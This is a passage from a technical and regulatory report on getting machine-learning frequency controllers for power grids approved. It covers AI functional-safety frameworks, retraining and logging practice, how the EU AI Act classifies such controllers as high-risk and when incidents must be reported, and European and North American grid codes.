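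The standard is still useful for everything around the network. The cap, the speed limit, the droop line and the switch to fallback are short, conventional programs that engineers can develop to whatever level the hazard analysis requires.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI by their role in a safety function. At one end, AI makes the safety decision. At the other, it has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. In the middle group, AI is outside the safety function but can make it act more often. The capped correction probably belongs in the middle group, and a controller that commands the whole response belongs in the first.

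The report also defines three classes of technology. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, extra methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no known methods are adequate for the third. A learned droop curve with frequency as its only input might qualify for the first class, since an engineer can draw it and check every point. A network with many inputs would be in the second class at best. But TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a supplier can't claim to comply with it.

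AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is the closest thing to a template for the learned part. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces a piece of the safety argument and the evidence for it. In the data stage, engineers have to show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a frequency controller, a balanced set would include far more large losses at low inertia than the grid's own records do.

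AMLAS fits reinforcement learning less well because it assumes that engineers collect a data set before training. An RL agent generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the simulator and the reward need the scrutiny that AMLAS gives to the data. AMLAS also starts from existing safety requirements for the learned component, so a hazard analysis such as STPA has to come first. AMLAS alone wouldn't reveal, for example, that thirty batteries can oscillate together even when each one works correctly.

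A sensible approach is to use IEC 61508 for the conventional safeguards and AMLAS for the neural network, and to connect them in the top-level calculation. If the neural network performs worse than its AMLAS evidence suggested, the safeguards still limit the damage.

### Retraining, logging and re-approval

Approval covers one set of weights on one grid, and either can change. The table suggests what engineers should repeat.

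| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, however small the difference | Every stage, starting with simulation |
| New inverter, sensor or measurement firmware | Hardware tests of delay and phase steps, then the stability check |
| More plants running the same software | The total cap and the combined slope |
| Higher cap | The top-level calculation and a separate review |
| Lower minimum inertia, or a larger possible loss | The top-level calculation, even though the software is the same |
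| An unexplained action | Return to the previous stage until someone has explained it |

A change in grid inertia is the one that a battery owner could most easily miss. NESO lowered Britain's minimum inertia requirement twice during 2024, so a plant approved before then could have ended up outside its operating limits even though nobody had modified it. The grid operator should therefore keep a list of the safety cases that depend on its figures.

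Once a retrained version has passed its tests, engineers can install it at just one of the three plants for a few months, so that any mistake in it affects at most 33 MW. They can keep the old version ready to reinstall if needed. Retraining restarts the approval, so it should offer enough improvement to justify repeating that work.

Logging fifty values ten times a second, at eight bytes each, produces about 126 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Each plant should also save the raw voltage waveform for several seconds around every disturbance. After the 2016 fire in California, manufacturers needed such recordings to reproduce the false reading of 57 Hz.

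Monitoring also needs thresholds set in advance, so that staff don't explain away unusual months. Suppose the safeguards activated during an average of two separate events a month while the controller was being assessed for approval, with three plants reacting to the same phase step counted as one event. At that rate, seven or more events in one month would happen by chance only about once in 18 years, so a month like that is a good reason to fade out the correction and investigate.

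### "Safety component" and "critical entity" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, document the design, and build in logging and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include use as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply.

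European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A supplier therefore has no official technical standard for the robustness of a frequency controller.

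Systems already in service before the new date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that installs a controller in November 2027 could argue that later retraining leaves the design unchanged, but that argument is weak from an engineering standpoint because retraining can change how a controller behaves. When Shamseldein retrained a secondary controller, the share of commands that safety checks overrode rose from under 1% to 14%.

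Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrows the first criterion. A system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency.

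The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, two months before the amendment, and set a stricter test. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and perform one of six functions: detecting danger, detecting urgent maintenance needs, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The list does not include components that qualify only because their failure would be dangerous, although the amended Act still allows them to qualify.

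Under the draft's other condition, the system is high-risk only if a "critical entity" uses it, meaning an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same software is outside the category when any other company uses it. Companies that operate storage or groups of small batteries can be critical entities, but a small owner may well not be one. If thirty such owners each ran a 100 MW battery with the same neural network, 3 GW of batteries running identical software would fall outside the category. Because the condition is based on each company's importance, it misses the danger created by many companies sharing the software.

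### Comparing the Commission's electricity examples

| AI system in the draft | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, or for later improvements | No | It only adds to the information behind a decision |
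| Predicts outages and warns the control centre | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act itself |
| Forecasts imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |

The first two systems could be the same program, since both find unusual patterns while the grid is running and leave the decision to a person. The difference seems to be the purpose the provider writes down, which gives the provider a good deal of control over whether the system counts as high-risk. The reasoning about human operators is also hard to follow, because the European Commission explains elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk.

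The draft's most surprising exclusion is the imbalance forecast. The draft accepts that a forecast error could affect grid stability and lead to a malfunction in the electricity supply, but excludes the forecast on the grounds that it has no direct link to harm. Britain's forecast error in June 2026 shows how much a forecast can matter.

A forecast that feeds directly into a controller may be treated differently, because AI systems that work together count as a single system under the draft. Splitting a high-risk controller into a harmless-looking predictor and a simple actuator therefore wouldn't avoid the duties.

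### Is a frequency controller high-risk?

None of the electricity examples is a controller that acts by itself, so a provider has to argue from the general rules.

A frequency controller arguably qualifies as high-risk because it limits physical harm by preventing abnormal frequencies, which can damage power stations. The draft's closest comparison is a system that monitors vehicles and adjusts traffic lights, which it counts as high-risk. A battery that monitors frequency and adjusts its power works in much the same way. The Act also addresses failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale, as a national blackout could.

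A provider could counter that the battery sells a service, which its software automates and optimises. Failure usually causes a loss of supply rather than damage to the grid's equipment, and the draft distinguishes the availability of a service from physical integrity. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Droop control and load-shedding relays are both backups, although the relays protect the grid by cutting off customers.

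Recital 55 of the Act provides another argument for exclusion. It describes safety components as systems that infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, and a grid can't function without frequency control. But the draft uses this idea both to include systems and to exclude them. It classifies a detector of heavy objects on bridges as high-risk partly because the bridge can be managed without it, and it excludes a traffic-analysis tool partly because traffic can flow without it.

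A learned load-shedding agent at a critical entity is probably high-risk, because its sole purpose is to stop a collapse. So is a controller that commands most of the fast response. The capped correction on top of droop is probably not, since the grid stays above 49.0 Hz even if the correction is wrong throughout. A secondary controller could be classified either way. Legal 500 notes that under the draft, a restriction in the terms of use isn't enough if the marketing promotes a high-risk use. A brochure promising to "prevent blackouts" would therefore weaken a provider's case that its controller isn't high-risk.

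The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The final guidelines will have to take account of the July definition, so anyone classifying a controller now should record the reasons and expect to revisit them.

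High-risk status would not require an independent assessment. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance. Self-certification didn't prevent the failure at Hornsea 1. An operator that wants an independent assessment will have to require one in its contract.

The Act gives change control some legal force. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that sets out in advance how it will retrain and retest the network can therefore update it later without repeating the assessment. A battery owner that retrains the network on its own data, outside that plan, could take on the provider's role and legal duties.

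### When a blackout is a reportable AI incident

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national authority. The Act recognises four grounds:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most blackouts would not qualify on the second ground because the disruption must be "irreversible". In September 2025, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gave examples of irreversible disruption, such as having to rebuild physical infrastructure or losing a substation that would take years to replace. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of the April 2025 blackout. If a learned controller had caused that blackout without destroying equipment, it would apparently not have been reportable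 on this ground. Final guidance could interpret "irreversible" more broadly but couldn't remove the requirement, which is in the Act itself.

A large blackout could still qualify in other ways, because the Act covers indirect harm. If a patient died after a home ventilator lost power, the provider would have ten days to report it. Admission to hospital counts as serious harm to health, which the provider would have to report within 15 days. Property damage could also count, for example if solidifying metal ruined a smelter. The fundamental-rights ground is unlikely to apply, since the draft limits it to large-scale interference with rights, such as discrimination in recruitment.

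Irreversible disruption has the shortest reporting deadline, at two days, and a provider that is still unsure by then should send an initial report. In practice, the reporting duty therefore doesn't cover near misses, or blackouts that end within hours and cause no known injury or lasting damage. For example, nobody would have to report a battery under the Act if it charged when it should have discharged on a day when the grid had plenty of spare capacity, even though the error would give valuable warning without affecting customers.

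Cause is harder to establish than harm. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. In the worked example, 0.3 GW of batteries starting 2.2 seconds late lowers the nadir by 0.11 Hz. If frequency fell to 48.77 Hz, a simulation with the batteries on time would give 48.88 Hz, above the load-shedding threshold, so the late response would have caused the load shedding. If frequency fell to 48.60 Hz, the relays would have started disconnecting customers even with the batteries on time, although the delay might still have caused some of the disconnections. A provider needs accurate timestamps and the grid operator's data to do this calculation.

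The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The European Commission's examples include software updates, changed settings and overwritten training data. A prompt repair like the next-day update at Hornsea 1 could destroy evidence, and a controller that keeps learning would alter itself. The plant should therefore fall back to droop, save a copy of the weights and logs, and leave the neural network unchanged until the authorities know what the provider intends to do.

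In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have been published. The delay may make little difference for now. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the reporting duty probably will not apply to any frequency controller before December 2027.

Other EU laws cover some of what the AI Act misses. Critical entities must notify their national authority of significant disruptions within 24 hours, whether or not the damage is permanent, and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity has its own notification rules. But the company running the infrastructure files those reports, and it may not know that a supplier's neural network was involved.

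### Grid codes and guidance that apply without the AI Act

Europe's grid rules apply to a controller's behaviour, however engineers designed it. On the continent, a plant that sells primary response must deliver all of it within 30 seconds and pass the transmission operator's qualification tests. It must requalify every five years, or sooner if the equipment changes. The rule doesn't mention neural networks, so operators should state in their contracts that new weights count as changed equipment.

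The EU's emergency code requires a battery that is charging to switch to discharging before load shedding starts, within a time set by the operator, or to disconnect if it can't switch. This applies only if frequency isn't falling too fast. A formal proof that the neural network never commands charging below 49.8 Hz would be good evidence of compliance, but a few lines of conventional code that block charging below that frequency would be better. The EU's 2016 connection code for generators doesn't cover batteries, though the EU energy regulators' agency proposed in 2023 to extend it to them.

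In North America, three NERC standards matter most:

| Standard | Requirement | Gap for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| BAL-003, frequency response | Each balancing area must provide enough response, measured as the median over the year's selected disturbances | A median hides occasional failures |
| PRC-006, load shedding | The programme must stop frequency falling too far when generation is up to 25% short of demand, with a new assessment at least every five years | A network that learns between assessments could change the result |
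| PRC-012, remedial action schemes | A reliability coordinator reviews each new or functionally modified scheme before it enters service, and owners analyse every operation | Governors and AGC are outside the definition |

Because the annual score is a median, a balancing area that responded well in 20 of 25 disturbances and badly in five could still score well, even if those five were the only ones at low inertia. An approver should look at the individual results as well as the annual score.

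A remedial action scheme detects predetermined conditions on the grid and responds automatically, for example by tripping generators or disconnecting customers. Karacelebi and Cremer's learned trigger, which opened transmission lines, would probably need this review, although its conditions are hard to describe as predetermined because it retrains on each disturbance as it happens. A learned secondary controller could control far more power without needing the review, because NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes AGC. Grid operators could voluntarily put learned AGC through the same process.

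British guidance is less specific. Ofgem's May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector covers governance, risk and staff competence. It creates no new legal duties, and existing licence conditions and safety law still apply. Because it sets no limits on delay or failure rates, it is more useful for deciding who is responsible for a controller than whether the controller is safe.

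In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australian and other partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people involved in critical decisions, plan for AI failures, and keep large language models away from safety decisions. They also prefer designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it a route back into the control network. An advisory tool can follow all of this, but a frequency controller can't wait for a person and needs a route to the inverters. For such a controller, the advice that matters is to plan for failure, and keeping droop running at all times is a direct way to do that.

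None of these rules gives a grid operator a complete list of the machine-learning controllers already connected. New York's audit of how utilities use AI could start such a list for that state if the auditors ask how many megawatts each system can move without approval.
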